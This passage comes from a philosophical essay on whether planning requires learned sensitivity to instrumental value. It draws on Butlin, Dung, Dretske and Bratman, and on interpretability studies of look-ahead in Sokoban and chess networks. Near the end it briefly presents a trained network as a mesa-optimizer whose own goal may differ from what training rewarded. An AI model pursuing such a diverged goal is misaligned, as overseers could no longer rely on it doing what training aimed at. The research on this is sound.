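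Joining the steps into a unit might help, since such a unit resembles an option, which someone could start on Sunday and finish on Monday. But this works only if they don't interrupt it when they face Monday's effort, and the explanation then relies on the resistance to reconsideration that Bratman describes. The paper concludes that memory must retain the commitment itself, as well as facts and past experiences to use in new calculations. That seems right for someone who would otherwise give in, although Ainslie's test cases suggest that a person might also follow through by calculating differently.

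### Choosing afresh and following a written plan

AlphaZero searches again before every move. It might find a good sequence of ten moves, play the first and then abandon the rest, even if its opponent replied as expected. Bratman and colleagues distinguish plans that an agent has adopted from plans that are only recipes it knows about. In their terms, AlphaZero has recipes but hasn't adopted any. It would come closer to having an intention if a programmer made it play the next move in the sequence without searching again, but it would probably play worse. It would be strange if this change turned it into a planner. Bratman's conditions seem better as an account of how agents with limited time and changeable preferences manage their plans than as a requirement for planning in general.

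A system can also have commitments without sensitivity to instrumental value, or the sensitivity without the commitments. A Q-learning system is sensitive to instrumental value but fetches the key without settling what it will do next. Rosie could have commitments even if a programmer had written all of its rules and it had learned nothing.

An agent built around a language model can write a list of steps and read it before each action. If the list includes fetching the key and opening the box, the agent's choice about the box can depend directly on its earlier decision, because the list is part of its input. Whether the agent has a plan in Bratman's sense depends on how it uses the list. To test this, an experimenter could put two copies of the agent in the same situation, both holding the key, give the list to only one of them, and offer each 10.3 for the key. If the copy without the list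 sold the key and the copy with it opened the box, the list would have worked like a commitment. The experimenter could then raise the offer to 15 to see whether the agent ever reconsiders, or replace the list with one that mentions only the box to see whether the agent works out that it needs the key.

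## Does the sensitivity have to be learned?

A programmer could write every rule that Rosie, the repair robot, follows, including its rules for making plans and keeping to them. Rosie would then not meet Dung's requirements, because it would have learned none of these rules. It is easy to confuse the claim that nothing plans unless it has learned to with the claim that a system can plan without learning, but that this doesn't make it more of an agent.

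Butlin requires learning only for agency, since he calls a program a planner even if it works entirely from a model that a programmer supplied. Dung requires learning because he thinks planning adds to agency only where there is some flexibility. That reason doesn't support the stronger claim that planning itself requires learning. But Dung's summary table lists "learned sensitivity to instrumental value" as a feature of planning itself, so a reader could easily take him to mean that nothing plans without learning.

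The phrase "learned sensitivity" is also a little misleading. A Q-learning system learns that fetching the key is worth 9, but a programmer wrote the update rule that passes credit back from the box to the key. Butlin describes the sensitivity in reinforcement learning as "built into the algorithm". The system learns which actions have instrumental value. Dung probably means this too, since he explains that a system's representations of instrumental relations can't all be hard-wired. The dispute is therefore about whether a system has to learn these relations for itself.

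### Planners that learn nothing

A *classical planner* is a program that finds a sequence of actions using a programmer's descriptions of what must be true before each action and what the action makes true.

| Action | What must be true first | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| Take the coin | The system is at the start | The system has the coin |
| Fetch the key | The system is at the start | The system holds the key |
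| Open the box | The system holds the key | The system has what is in the box |

If the goal is to have what is in the box, the planner can work backwards. The only way to achieve the goal is to open the box, which requires the key. The only way to get the key is to fetch it, which the system can do from the start. The plan is to fetch the key and then open the box, although the planner has never done either.

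Suppose someone locks the key in a drawer that opens with a code, and writes the code on a note. Once the programmer describes the drawer and the note, the planner finds a four-step plan: read the note, open the drawer, fetch the key and open the box. A Q-learning system would have to find this sequence by trying actions. With two options at each step, random choices would get all four steps right about once in 16 episodes, and the system would then have to make several more passes through the sequence before credit reached the first step, reading the note.

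Dung's reason for excluding hard-wired behaviour fits the maze robot, which can only follow one route. It fits the classical planner much less well, because the planner can solve problems that nobody prepared it for. For example, it used separate facts about the note, the drawer and the key to work out that reading the note would help it open the box. A chess program with the rules and a formula for evaluating positions is flexible in the same way, since it can find a good move in a position that has never occurred.

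Dung describes flexibility as the ability to *learn* instrumental relations. If he insists on that definition, he needs some other reason to think that planning without learning doesn't count. Butlin's wording isn't entirely consistent. His conclusion says that an agent's dispositions must come from "learning or reasoning" that is sensitive to instrumental value. A classical planner reasons in this way, so it would qualify by that sentence alone, although he explicitly excludes it elsewhere.

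### Dretske's argument from explanation

The learning requirement comes from Dretske, who wanted to explain how thoughts could make a difference to behaviour. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate his approach with a friend's garage door, which opens as the day gets warmer. The *triggering* explanation is that the heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. A *structuring* explanation tells us why the system has the connections it has, in this case why someone connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out in warm weather, or perhaps it was a joke.

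Dretske's main example of a structuring explanation is a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. The rat has a brain state that indicates when the light is on. As with the bird that learned to eat red pellets, this state comes to control the behaviour because of what it indicates. If the food had not depended on the light, the state would never have gained that control. Once it has, Dretske considers the state a belief, or at least a primitive kind of belief.

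An engineer also chooses a thermostat's metal strip because of what it indicates. But the engineer's knowledge and wishes explain that choice, so it is no evidence that the thermostat has any of its own. This seems to be the best argument for requiring that the sensitivity be learned. A robot programmed to fetch the key does so because the programmer knew about the box, whereas a robot that learned to fetch the key does so because of what happened when it fetched the key before.

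Butlin discusses a simpler argument for requiring learning, which is that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents. Dretske's example is the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant must have some internal state that tracks the season and causes the change. Butlin thinks it would be unappealing to call the plant an agent, but he finds the argument unsatisfying as a response to Dretske's critics. It shows that an account of agency needs to exclude some things, but learning may not be the right way to exclude them. Intuitions about plants also differ. Calvo Garzón (2011) stresses what plants and animals have in common, and thinks we can learn a lot from treating plants as organisms that behave.

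These cases matter even less for planning, because a theory of planning can exclude both the thermostat and the flower without mentioning learning. Unlike the classical planner, which passes up the coin, neither of them gives up one result to get a better one later.

According to Butlin, Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence has to come from learning and no artificial system's intelligence does. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in neural networks. Anyone who thinks that AlexNet or DQN really learns can accept the learning requirement and reject Dretske's conclusion. Lockery and Stich think his account is useful for studying animals but a poor model of human thought.

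### Autonomy and control

Butlin suggests that the requirement could get further support from autonomy as Russell and Norvig define it in their textbook on artificial intelligence. In their sense, an agent is autonomous to the extent that it doesn't depend on what its designers knew. Butlin extends this to any information that contributed to an agent's initial form, which would presumably include an animal's genes. He then says that a full justification would take more work, and grants Dretske the point to discuss something else. Butlin's paper therefore offers little argument for the requirement to Dung, who follows him on it.

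Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, offers a longer defence. He argues that an agent must control what it does, and so must own the mechanism that produces its behaviour, which it comes to do by learning. On his view, we weren't agents when we were born, but became agents by acting on the world and noticing how it responded. Learning must involve more than being affected by the past if it is to give control.

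Räz uses a simple learning system to illustrate this process. The system is a network in which activity passes from what it perceives to what it does, with a certain probability for each connection. Rewards change these probabilities. In one game, an attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves that way, and the system has to block it by making the same move. At first, the system has not yet learned what the arrows mean. As it learns, control passes from its designers to the system. Räz credits Dennett with a similar idea about designers gradually handing control to an artificial agent.

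This is a plausible account of how a response can come to belong to a system. But in the basic game, the right move depends only on the current arrow, much as the right advertisement depends only on the current visitor to a website, so the system can learn to do well without giving up anything now for something later. The game therefore can't show that a system has to learn to look ahead.

It's also doubtful that learning always takes more control away from designers than planning does. An engineer who trains a Q-learning system in the coin-and-key world can be almost as sure that it will learn to fetch the key as if she had programmed it to. But the programmer of a classical planner may have no idea what it will do about a drawer, a note and a locked box until it produces a plan. If a system has control when nobody else has settled what it will do, the planner seems to have more control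 here than the Q-learning system.

Dung's account already covers independence from designers under the dimension of autonomy, where he gives a high score to systems that rely more on learning than on innate knowledge. Cats score highly because they behave in varied ways and acquire new preferences during their lives. If planning also required learning, a classical planner would lose points on two dimensions for the same reason. It would be simpler to give it a high score for planning and a low one for autonomy, which would also suit Dung's aim of describing systems by their profiles rather than by one overall measure.

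### Learning, evolution and design

Butlin reports an important criticism of Dretske by Dennett, who asked why the connection between an internal state and a behaviour has to be learned. Evolution or a designer could also establish it.

Suppose a population of animals lives in the coin-and-key world. Each animal follows one of the four possible policies for one episode and leaves offspring in proportion to its reward. The offspring inherit its policy. If a quarter of the population starts with each policy, the animals that fetch the key and open the box make up 83% of the population after one generation, 98% after two and 99.8% after three. No animal has learned anything, but almost all of them now fetch the key because doing so let their ancestors open the box.

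Natural selection seems to come close to meeting Butlin's condition of sensitivity to instrumental value. He accepts Monte Carlo control because where an action leads affects the total reward, and under selection it affects the number of offspring in the same way. He could answer that Monte Carlo control credits individual choices, whereas selection only favours or eliminates whole animals. But if different genes control the choices at the start and at the box, and mating shuffles them, selection also credits the choices separately to some extent. In the first generation, carriers of the gene for fetching the key earn 5 on average, because half of them open the box and half drop the key. Carriers of the gene for taking the coin earn 1.

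Butlin compares selection and learning. Biologists often explain a trait by its earlier effects, as when they say that hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. Learning allows similar explanations, since a system repeats what has worked. Butlin doesn't think everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose, for example, might persist because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. But learning, like selection, can produce complex adaptations that reliably bring about particular results, and he follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in allowing both to create functions. He begins by saying that having a goal requires a history of "learning or selection of a particular kind", which makes it harder to see why his definition of an agent mentions only learning.

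One answer might be that individual animals act, but selection changes the population. When an animal learns, the same animal acts, gets the results and changes its behaviour. Butlin doesn't give Dennett this answer, but he attributes goals to whole systems because they interact with their environments over an episode. He also says it would count in favour of his account if it implied that most animals are agents and most populations are not.

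If someone empties the box, an animal with a fixed inherited policy will keep fetching the key for as long as it lives. A population of such animals can adapt, so it has the flexibility that Dung wants even though no single animal does. But it can adapt only through the few animals that take the coin. After three generations these are only 0.2% of the population, and with the box empty, the other 99.8% leave no offspring.

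*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, distinguishes acquiring a state that represents something from having a state that comes to represent something. A designer could give a machine states that are "destined" to acquire particular meanings once the machine is in use. For example, a robot could be built with a connection between seeing a key and picking it up, and its later experience with keys might give that connection its meaning. If so, Dretske could still require the robot to have interacted with keys, but not to have learned the connection.

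*Learning and Selection* argues that some learning processes are selection processes but many aren't. This would be a serious problem for anyone who thought that learning creates functions only because it is a kind of selection. Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect, and relies mainly on the fact that both learning and selection can explain a present feature by its earlier effects. But if he can accept such large differences between the two in his account of functions, he still has to explain to Dennett why these differences matter so much for agency.

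### After learning stops

Engineers sometimes train a system until it performs well enough and then switch off its learning. Suppose they do this to a Q-learning system whose estimates are 9 for fetching the key, 1 for taking the coin, 10 for opening the box and 0 for dropping the key. It will fetch the key every time, even after someone empties the box.

Butlin considers two criteria for whether such a system is an agent. One is whether it can learn to act for the sake of later rewards, and by that criterion this system was an agent during training but no longer is. The other is whether its outputs have the right kind of cause. This system still meets that criterion, because it fetches the key as a result of what it learned. Butlin finds the first criterion somewhat attractive but prefers the second. He thinks a theory of agency should begin with what makes an output an action, and that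 a system's history can explain why its actions count as successes or failures.

Dung's position is less clear. He says a learned sensitivity to instrumental value is enough for minimal planning. The frozen system has learned the key's value, so it seems to qualify. But he also says the required flexibility means that the system "is able to learn" instrumental relations, which the frozen system no longer can.

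A programmer could type the same four numbers into a new system that had never learned anything. The two systems would make the same choices in every situation, and neither could adjust to an empty box. Butlin can still distinguish them, because his theory concerns how behaviour came about. Dung can't easily do so if he requires learning for the sake of flexibility, because having learned in the past doesn't make a system flexible now.

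A frozen system can still be flexible. Suppose engineers train a system in many versions of the coin-and-key world, some with an empty box, and let it remember what it found in the last episode. It could learn the rule "take the coin if the box was empty last time". It would still follow this rule after its learning stopped, so it would switch to the coin after one wasted trip. A programmer could also write the same rule by hand. Flexibility therefore depends partly on what a policy can take into account.

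### Copying a planner

A network can also learn to behave like a planner without acting during training. An engineer can record what a planner does in each state of an environment, such as the coin-and-key world, and use supervised learning to train the network to choose the same actions.

Butlin denies that such a copy is an agent. In a sense, the copy fetches the key for its instrumental value, because that value explains why the planner fetched it and therefore why the training data contain that answer. But the copy's training, unlike reinforcement learning, did not depend on the consequences of its actions.

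This difference in training can affect behaviour. Suppose the copy controls a clumsy robot that loses the key 19 times out of 20 when it tries to open the box. Trying to open the box is then worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and fetching the key is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, less than the coin. A reinforcement learning system trained with the same robot would learn to take the coin. The copy would still fetch the key, because the planner it learned from never lost one, and training that only compares answers cannot show that fetching the key is no longer the better choice.

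The verdict is harder to accept when the original and the copy are identical. AlphaZero's network learns partly by predicting the results of AlphaZero's own searches. Suppose one engineer takes the trained network and lets it choose moves without any search. Another engineer saves all the positions, search results and winners from that training, and trains a new network on them in the same order and from the same starting weights. If nothing else differs, the two networks end up with the same weights and so choose the same moves. Yet on Butlin's account the original seems to be an agent, because AlphaZero's moves during training affected which positions it met next and its training was aimed at winning games, while the copy isn't an agent because it learned from a fixed set of records.

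Butlin could reply that identical things often differ in status because of their history. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, even if shops accept it. That may be a reasonable way to think about agency, but planning seems more like the ability to swim. Two people who can do the same things in the water can both swim, whether or not they took lessons. Dung's definition of planning concerns what a system is *able* to do, so if the original network can plan, the copy can too. If neither looks ahead when it chooses, both lack something that the full AlphaZero has, regardless of how they learned.

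### Chance duplicates

*Swampman*, a perfect replica of an adult human that emerges from a swamp by chance, is the most extreme test of a historical requirement. He has never learned anything, but he would walk to the shop for flour in the afternoon and have bread in the evening, like the person he resembles. Butlin accepts that, on his account, Swampman wouldn't be an agent at first. He cites Ruth Millikan and Shea, who also think that history matters for what a system's states mean.

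Cases like Swampman are common in small learning systems. Suppose a Q-learning system begins with random estimates instead of zeros. Half of the time it will initially prefer the key to the coin, and half of the time it will prefer opening the box to dropping the key. So one such system in four has the best policy before it learns anything. Butlin's view that systems become agents gradually as they learn seems right for most of these systems, because their estimates will change a great deal even if their choices stay the same.

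But suppose a system happened to be initialised with exactly the right estimates, 9 and 1 at the start and 10 and 0 with the key. Every temporal-difference error would then be 0, so learning would never change the estimates. The system's behaviour would be due entirely to luck, but it would still correct its estimates if someone emptied the box, as any other Q-learning system would. If agency requires learning to have *produced* a policy, this system would not be an agent for as long as its estimates stayed correct.

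Butlin can avoid this problem because he often describes learning as preserving what works, as well as changing what doesn't. After a few episodes, feedback has confirmed the system's estimates and would have changed them if they had been wrong, so learning helps to explain why it still fetches the key. By the same reasoning, Swampman would become an agent fairly soon, once his habits had had some success. But it would still be strange to say that he couldn't plan his first trip to the shop. If he compares routes, takes some money and turns back when he sees that the shop is closed, he is doing everything that planning seems to require. Someone could deny that his thoughts are really about the shop, since he has never encountered one, but that would be a claim about meaning in general rather than about planning.

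### Inherited and learned foresight in animals

Fixed routines in animals don't tell us whether adaptation has to come from learning, although they make the learning requirement attractive. *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents* (2013) gives the examples of a honeybee that keeps bouncing off a window and a moth that circles a light bulb. We tend to think of an animal as less of an agent when its behaviour is obviously automatic or repetitive, but this intuition is about its failure to adapt. A classical planner given a description of the window would look for another way out without having to learn.

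The ethologist Konrad Lorenz distinguished innate behaviour from learned behaviour, and both from behaviour that comes from insight. According to *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, a standard example of an innate routine, or *fixed action pattern*, is the way a greylag goose rolls an egg. The movement's value lies in what happens to the egg later. But a goose that completed the movement after someone had taken the egg away wouldn't be choosing each step based on what the previous one had achieved. It would be more like the maze robot than like a planner, even though natural selection had favoured the routine for its results.

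The boundary between inherited and learned behaviour isn't always clear. Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* describes how 20th-century arguments about it reshaped the study of animal behaviour. The ability to learn is itself inherited. Butlin notes that learning always comes from either natural selection or design, at least in real cases. An animal could therefore inherit its sensitivity to instrumental value, in the form of a brain that passes credit back to earlier actions, and still learn what is instrumentally valuable. Q-learning works the same way, since the rule for passing credit back is built in and the values of actions are learned.

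Dung's example of a minimal planner is the scrub jay, a bird that hides food and recovers it later. Hiding a nut resembles fetching the key, because the bird gives up something it could eat now. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The bird inherits a tendency to hide food, and would do so even if it never found any of it again.
- Hiding food has led to meals before, so the bird has come to value it. Psychologists call this *conditioned reinforcement*: something that regularly comes before a reward starts to work as a reward itself.
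- The bird predicts that it will be hungry in the morning and works out that a hidden nut will help.

Much of the interest in animal foresight concerns whether an animal does more than repeat actions that were rewarded. This doesn't matter for Dung's minimal planning, since conditioned reinforcement already involves learning the value of an action from what it leads to. Only a purely inherited tendency would fail his test. People who think planning requires a model would want evidence that the animal makes predictions.

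Conditioned reinforcement also has trouble with long delays, although how much depends on how we count steps. Suppose a bird hides a nut in the evening and eats it 12 hours later, when it is worth 10. If each minute is a step and γ is 0.99, hiding the nut is worth only about 0.007. If hiding the nut, sleeping and finding it each count as one step, hiding it is worth 8.1 even at γ = 0.9. So a delay of one night doesn't rule out conditioned reinforcement unless we know how the bird's brain discounts time.

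An experiment could test whether foresight is inherited or learned by using young birds that had never hidden food. One group would find their hidden nuts in the morning. For another group, the experimenter would remove the hidden nuts and provide the same breakfast whatever the birds had done. If both groups kept hiding equal amounts, the tendency would probably be inherited. If the birds that got their nuts back began to hide more, they would have learned from the results.

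An even better test would use a task that natural selection couldn't have prepared the birds for. They might have to put a blue token in a tray each evening to get breakfast from it the next morning. If they learned to do this, and birds that got the same breakfasts without tokens didn't, they must have learned the token's value, whatever they had inherited. To find out whether they also predicted what would happen the next morning, the experimenter could let them discover one day, with no tokens available, that the tray no longer gave breakfast, and then watch what they did that evening. The devaluation tests with rats use the same logic. Birds that had learned only to value the tokens would still put them in the tray, while birds that used what they had just learned about the tray would not.

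## Does a network trained on cumulative reward look ahead, or only react?

A bird that keeps putting tokens in a tray after the tray has stopped giving breakfast is responding to the evening and the token. The next morning plays no part in what it does. A network trained on cumulative reward could work like this all the time. Its training favours actions that have led to high returns, but the finished network may contain nothing that represents where those actions lead. In the coin-and-key world, a table with two rows is enough to get the highest return:

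| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| At the start | Fetch the key |
| Holding the key | Open the box |

The table contains no rewards, no values and no connection between its rows. If someone erased the second row, the system would still fetch the key. A policy gradient method could produce such a system, which would plan to a minimal degree by Dung's standard. But the system would never predict anything, and its training wouldn't either, because it only gives credit for rewards that have already arrived.

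### Turner's objection

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, but the network doesn't have to represent reward or aim at it. A network that fetches the key may therefore not represent the reward of 10 in the box.

Turner argued mainly against the assumption that trained agents will care about reward. His argument allows that they can look ahead, since a system could plan carefully for something other than reward. But his reasoning also supports the objection that they may only react. If training strengthens whatever worked, it will strengthen a successful reaction as readily as a successful prediction.

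One reply is that engineers use reinforcement learning because it produces agents that come close to maximising reward. Intelligence helps an agent do that, so training should strengthen useful kinds of thinking too. People have also disagreed about what "reward" means. When psychologists suggest that animals optimise the sum of their future rewards, they may just mean things the animal values, such as food, which would make the suggestion much less surprising. Turner rejected this reading.

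The reply about intelligence is somewhat persuasive, but only for tasks where reacting isn't good enough. In the coin-and-key world, a system that thought ahead would earn no more than the table. Sokoban is a harder puzzle game in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. An empty 8×8 grid can hold four boxes and a player in about 38 million ways, and each level has its own walls and targets, so a table with a row for every situation is impractical. A weaker form of the objection still applies, because a network might combine many rules of thumb, such as "don't push a box into a corner", and use them to solve new levels without ever representing a later move.

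### What would show that a network looks ahead

Three findings together would be good evidence of look-ahead:

- Researchers can read the network's later steps from its present activity.
- When they alter that activity, the network's actions change as the reading predicts.
- The network does better if it gets extra computation before it acts.

Each of these findings could occur without planning. Because the two-row table always leads to an open box, an observer can predict the box from the start, whether or not the network does. Altering a network's activity might change its next action directly, without involving any later step. Extra computation might just help the network recognise what is on the screen. It's much harder to explain all three findings together without planning, particularly if they concern the same activity.

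Extra time can help a network only if the network carries some of its activity from one step to the next, because a network that starts afresh at each step gives the same answer however often it sees the same input.

### Judging a network by its behaviour

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a network could learn to plan when nothing in its design or training was specifically for planning. The network was a *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM* (DRC), which keeps a set of numbers for each square of the game's grid. It repeatedly updates each square's numbers using those of nearby squares and remembers them at the next step. The DRC(3,3) version has three layers and runs through them three times before each action. It was trained on cumulative reward with an actor–critic method, receiving 10 for finishing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target,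 −1 for taking one off and a small penalty for each step.

The researchers looked for three behavioural features of planning: coping with new situations, learning from relatively little data and making use of extra time. They deliberately avoided defining planning by what happens inside a system, because they questioned whether a definition should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly.

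DRC(3,3) did well on all three. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a network designed to simulate the future. When Guez and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on those it had trained on, while a smaller DRC did 33.5% worse. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When it was made to stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler network with memory, but without the grid structure, did not benefit from the extra steps.

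Of these results, the high score is the least convincing evidence that the network looks ahead, because an ordinary image-processing network with no memory solved 92% of the levels, and a deeper one solved 96%. The benefit from standing still is more interesting. The board hasn't changed and the network has received no new information, so something in its memory must be improving, but we can't tell what from its behaviour.

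### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) and examined its internals to find out whether it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They read its activity with *probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activity. Each layer of this network has 32 numbers for each square. The probe uses weighted sums of these numbers to score five possible answers: the next box to leave the square will go up, down, left or right, or no box will ever leave it again. It predicts the answer with the highest score.

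Suppose a square had only two numbers, 2 and 1.5, and that the first was the score for "right" and the second was the score for "down". The probe would predict "right". An *intervention* adds the probe's weights for another answer to the network's numbers. The weights for "down" are 0 and 1, so adding them gives 2 and 2.5, and the probe now predicts "down". This change in the prediction follows from the arithmetic. The experiment tests whether the network then pushes the box down.

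Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes, labelling each square with what eventually happened there. They trained another set of probes to predict the player's own movements. Both sets did far better than similar probes that received the board instead of the network's activity. This comparison was useful because in an easy level the board alone might be enough to predict what the network will do. The probes had only 160 weights each, so they were very unlikely to be solving the puzzles themselves.

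The interventions used 200 levels built with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 built with a short and a long route for a box. Without an intervention, the network took the short route. Each intervention marked the squares on the short route as "never" and added a push in the right direction at the start of the long one. It counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

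| What they altered | Success in layer 1 | Success in layer 3 | Random change in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 94.6% | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 56.2% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These are large effects, and in the paper's examples the network's displayed plan changed along with its behaviour. However, the objection about triggering an action directly applies to part of the intervention, because the push at the beginning of the long route could simply trigger a step there. Marking later squares as "never" is better evidence, since it affects moves the network would make only after several steps.

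### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues applied the probe to every square, drew the network's plan as a set of arrows, and watched it develop between actions. The network extends several short chains of arrows at the same time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they connect. This resembles *bidirectional search*, which works from both ends of a problem, and differs from the forward search in programs such as AlphaZero.

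The plan also changes. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. In another, the network changed which box would go to which target. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, the arrows gradually got better at predicting what the network would eventually do. This suggests that extra time improves the plan, which the earlier study had not shown.

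They also tested copies of the network saved at intervals during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies began to benefit reliably from extra time only once probes could read their plans well. The network's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it revises its plans without any further learning.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker than the rest. Bush and colleagues infer this evaluation mostly from examples in which a good route replaces a bad one. But a chain of arrows might disappear because it ran into a wall, even if the network never estimated how good the whole route was.

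### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another DRC(3,3) at about the same time. Their probe for the boxes predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. Their interventions were less successful than those of Bush and colleagues, perhaps because they used difficult standard levels instead of specially made ones. Altering the predicted direction of a box changed the push accordingly in 49% of cases. The network often did not make the new push when it would have left the box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success for any of them. Even by this count, it was only 20.7% for the player's movements.

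Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces the reward by 0.1. They suspected that the network does this to gain time for computation, and tested the idea in several ways.

- Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, when a hasty push can do the most damage.
- At the start of a circle the plan was worse than usual for that point in a level, and it then improved faster than usual.
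- Six steps of standing still at the beginning removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When they trained networks that could wait for a smaller penalty than moving, the networks replaced many of the circling steps with waiting.

Walking in a circle is similar to fetching the key. It earns no reward and incurs a small penalty, so it is worth doing only because it leads to better pushes later. Here the benefit comes from a change inside the network, while the board stays the same. The network might still have learned to circle as a reaction to having an unfinished plan, without predicting that the plan will improve.

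Extra time seems to help by preventing greedy moves. Some levels were solved only when the network had six extra steps. Without them, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which presumably blocked the way for the other boxes.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from *search*, which involves generating several plans, predicting how good each would be and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that their network doesn't search. They could not find a value attached to each plan, and the levels where the network needed more thinking time weren't the ones that required more computation from a standard search program.

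### The planner in the weights

A probe can pick up activity that merely accompanies the plan, so Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's individual *channels*. Each channel holds one number for each square. In one channel, for instance, a high number means that a box on that square will go right. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels work like this and together hold the planned movements of the boxes and the player.

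To test these labels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recalculate it from the current board. Erasing the 59 plan channels reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%. So the network relies on the plan it already has instead of simply making a new one at every step, as R-Max does. This is closer to what Bratman means by a plan, although the network readily drops its plan when a better one appears.

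The plan grows through the connections between channels. Activity in the "right" channel spreads one square to the right, which is where a box would be after a push in that direction. Other connections spread activity backward from the targets or turn it through a corner. At a wall, the network adds negative numbers, which spread back along the chain of activity and erase it so that another route can take over. If two routes lead from the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of connection in four other networks they trained from different starting weights. By making the spreading connections 1.4 times as strong, they also got a network trained only on 10×10 levels to solve a 40×40 level.

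These connections encode how each action changes a box's position, so they form part of an environment model. The training method was model-free, but that term describes how the network learned, not whether the trained network contains a model. If planning requires consulting a model before acting, this network has a fairly good claim to plan, and it would be odd to deny that just because the model developed on its own.

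The competition between routes also somewhat resembles search, which the earlier study hadn't found. In a level with two equally good routes, the network represented both and then chose one. But the network doesn't compare the routes' predicted returns. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so an estimate of return should be lower for a longer route, and Taufeeque and colleagues found no such reduction in the plan channels. The network usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

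This result supports Turner, but not the claim that the network only reacts. Training on reward produced a network that looks ahead, but it doesn't choose between plans using an accurate estimate of reward. This does little harm in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own reasoning. The goal of such a system may differ from what training rewarded.

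### Chess without search

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a network with the same kind of built-in search as AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes each position once and outputs a probability for each move, and it is still rated above 2600 on the website Lichess.

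The network is a 15-layer *transformer*. It keeps a set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and its *attention heads* move information between squares. Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

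To test this, they used *activation patching*. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, chosen to affect the strong network's choice of move much more than the weak one's. They then ran the strong network on the original position, but replaced its activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position. In layer 10, patching the square of the player's second move, such as h4, reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the squares not directly involved in each puzzle would, on average, have lowered it only to about 37%.

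One attention head often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set that connection to zero and left the head's other 4,095 connections intact. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. They also trained a probe to predict the later move, and it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

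This avoids the problem of intervening directly on the next action, because interfering with a later move changed the first move. But the network was trained by supervised learning on the results of searches by an earlier version of the program, not on cumulative reward. It is therefore a copy of a planner, and Butlin wouldn't count such a copy as an agent. The experiments can't show that cumulative reward produces look-ahead. They do suggest that a network can acquire look-ahead by learning to match a planner's choices, which is a problem for the view that such a copy must lack something the planner has.

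Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer sequences. He found signs that the network considers moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, which seems to be near its limit. In puzzles with two promising lines of play, interfering with the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, so it evidently considers more than one. How it does this depends heavily on the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. In some other types of puzzle, no single head matters much.

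### When look-ahead doesn't decide the move

A network can also look ahead, find the right move and play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the chess network's activity after each layer to calculate which move it would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first after some intermediate layer but not after the final one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

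Look-ahead seemed to be working even in these puzzles, which the network had failed. The later moves still affected the probability of the correct first move, and a probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safe play. When they altered its activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same change made it fail some that it had previously solved, but it solved many more that it had previously failed.

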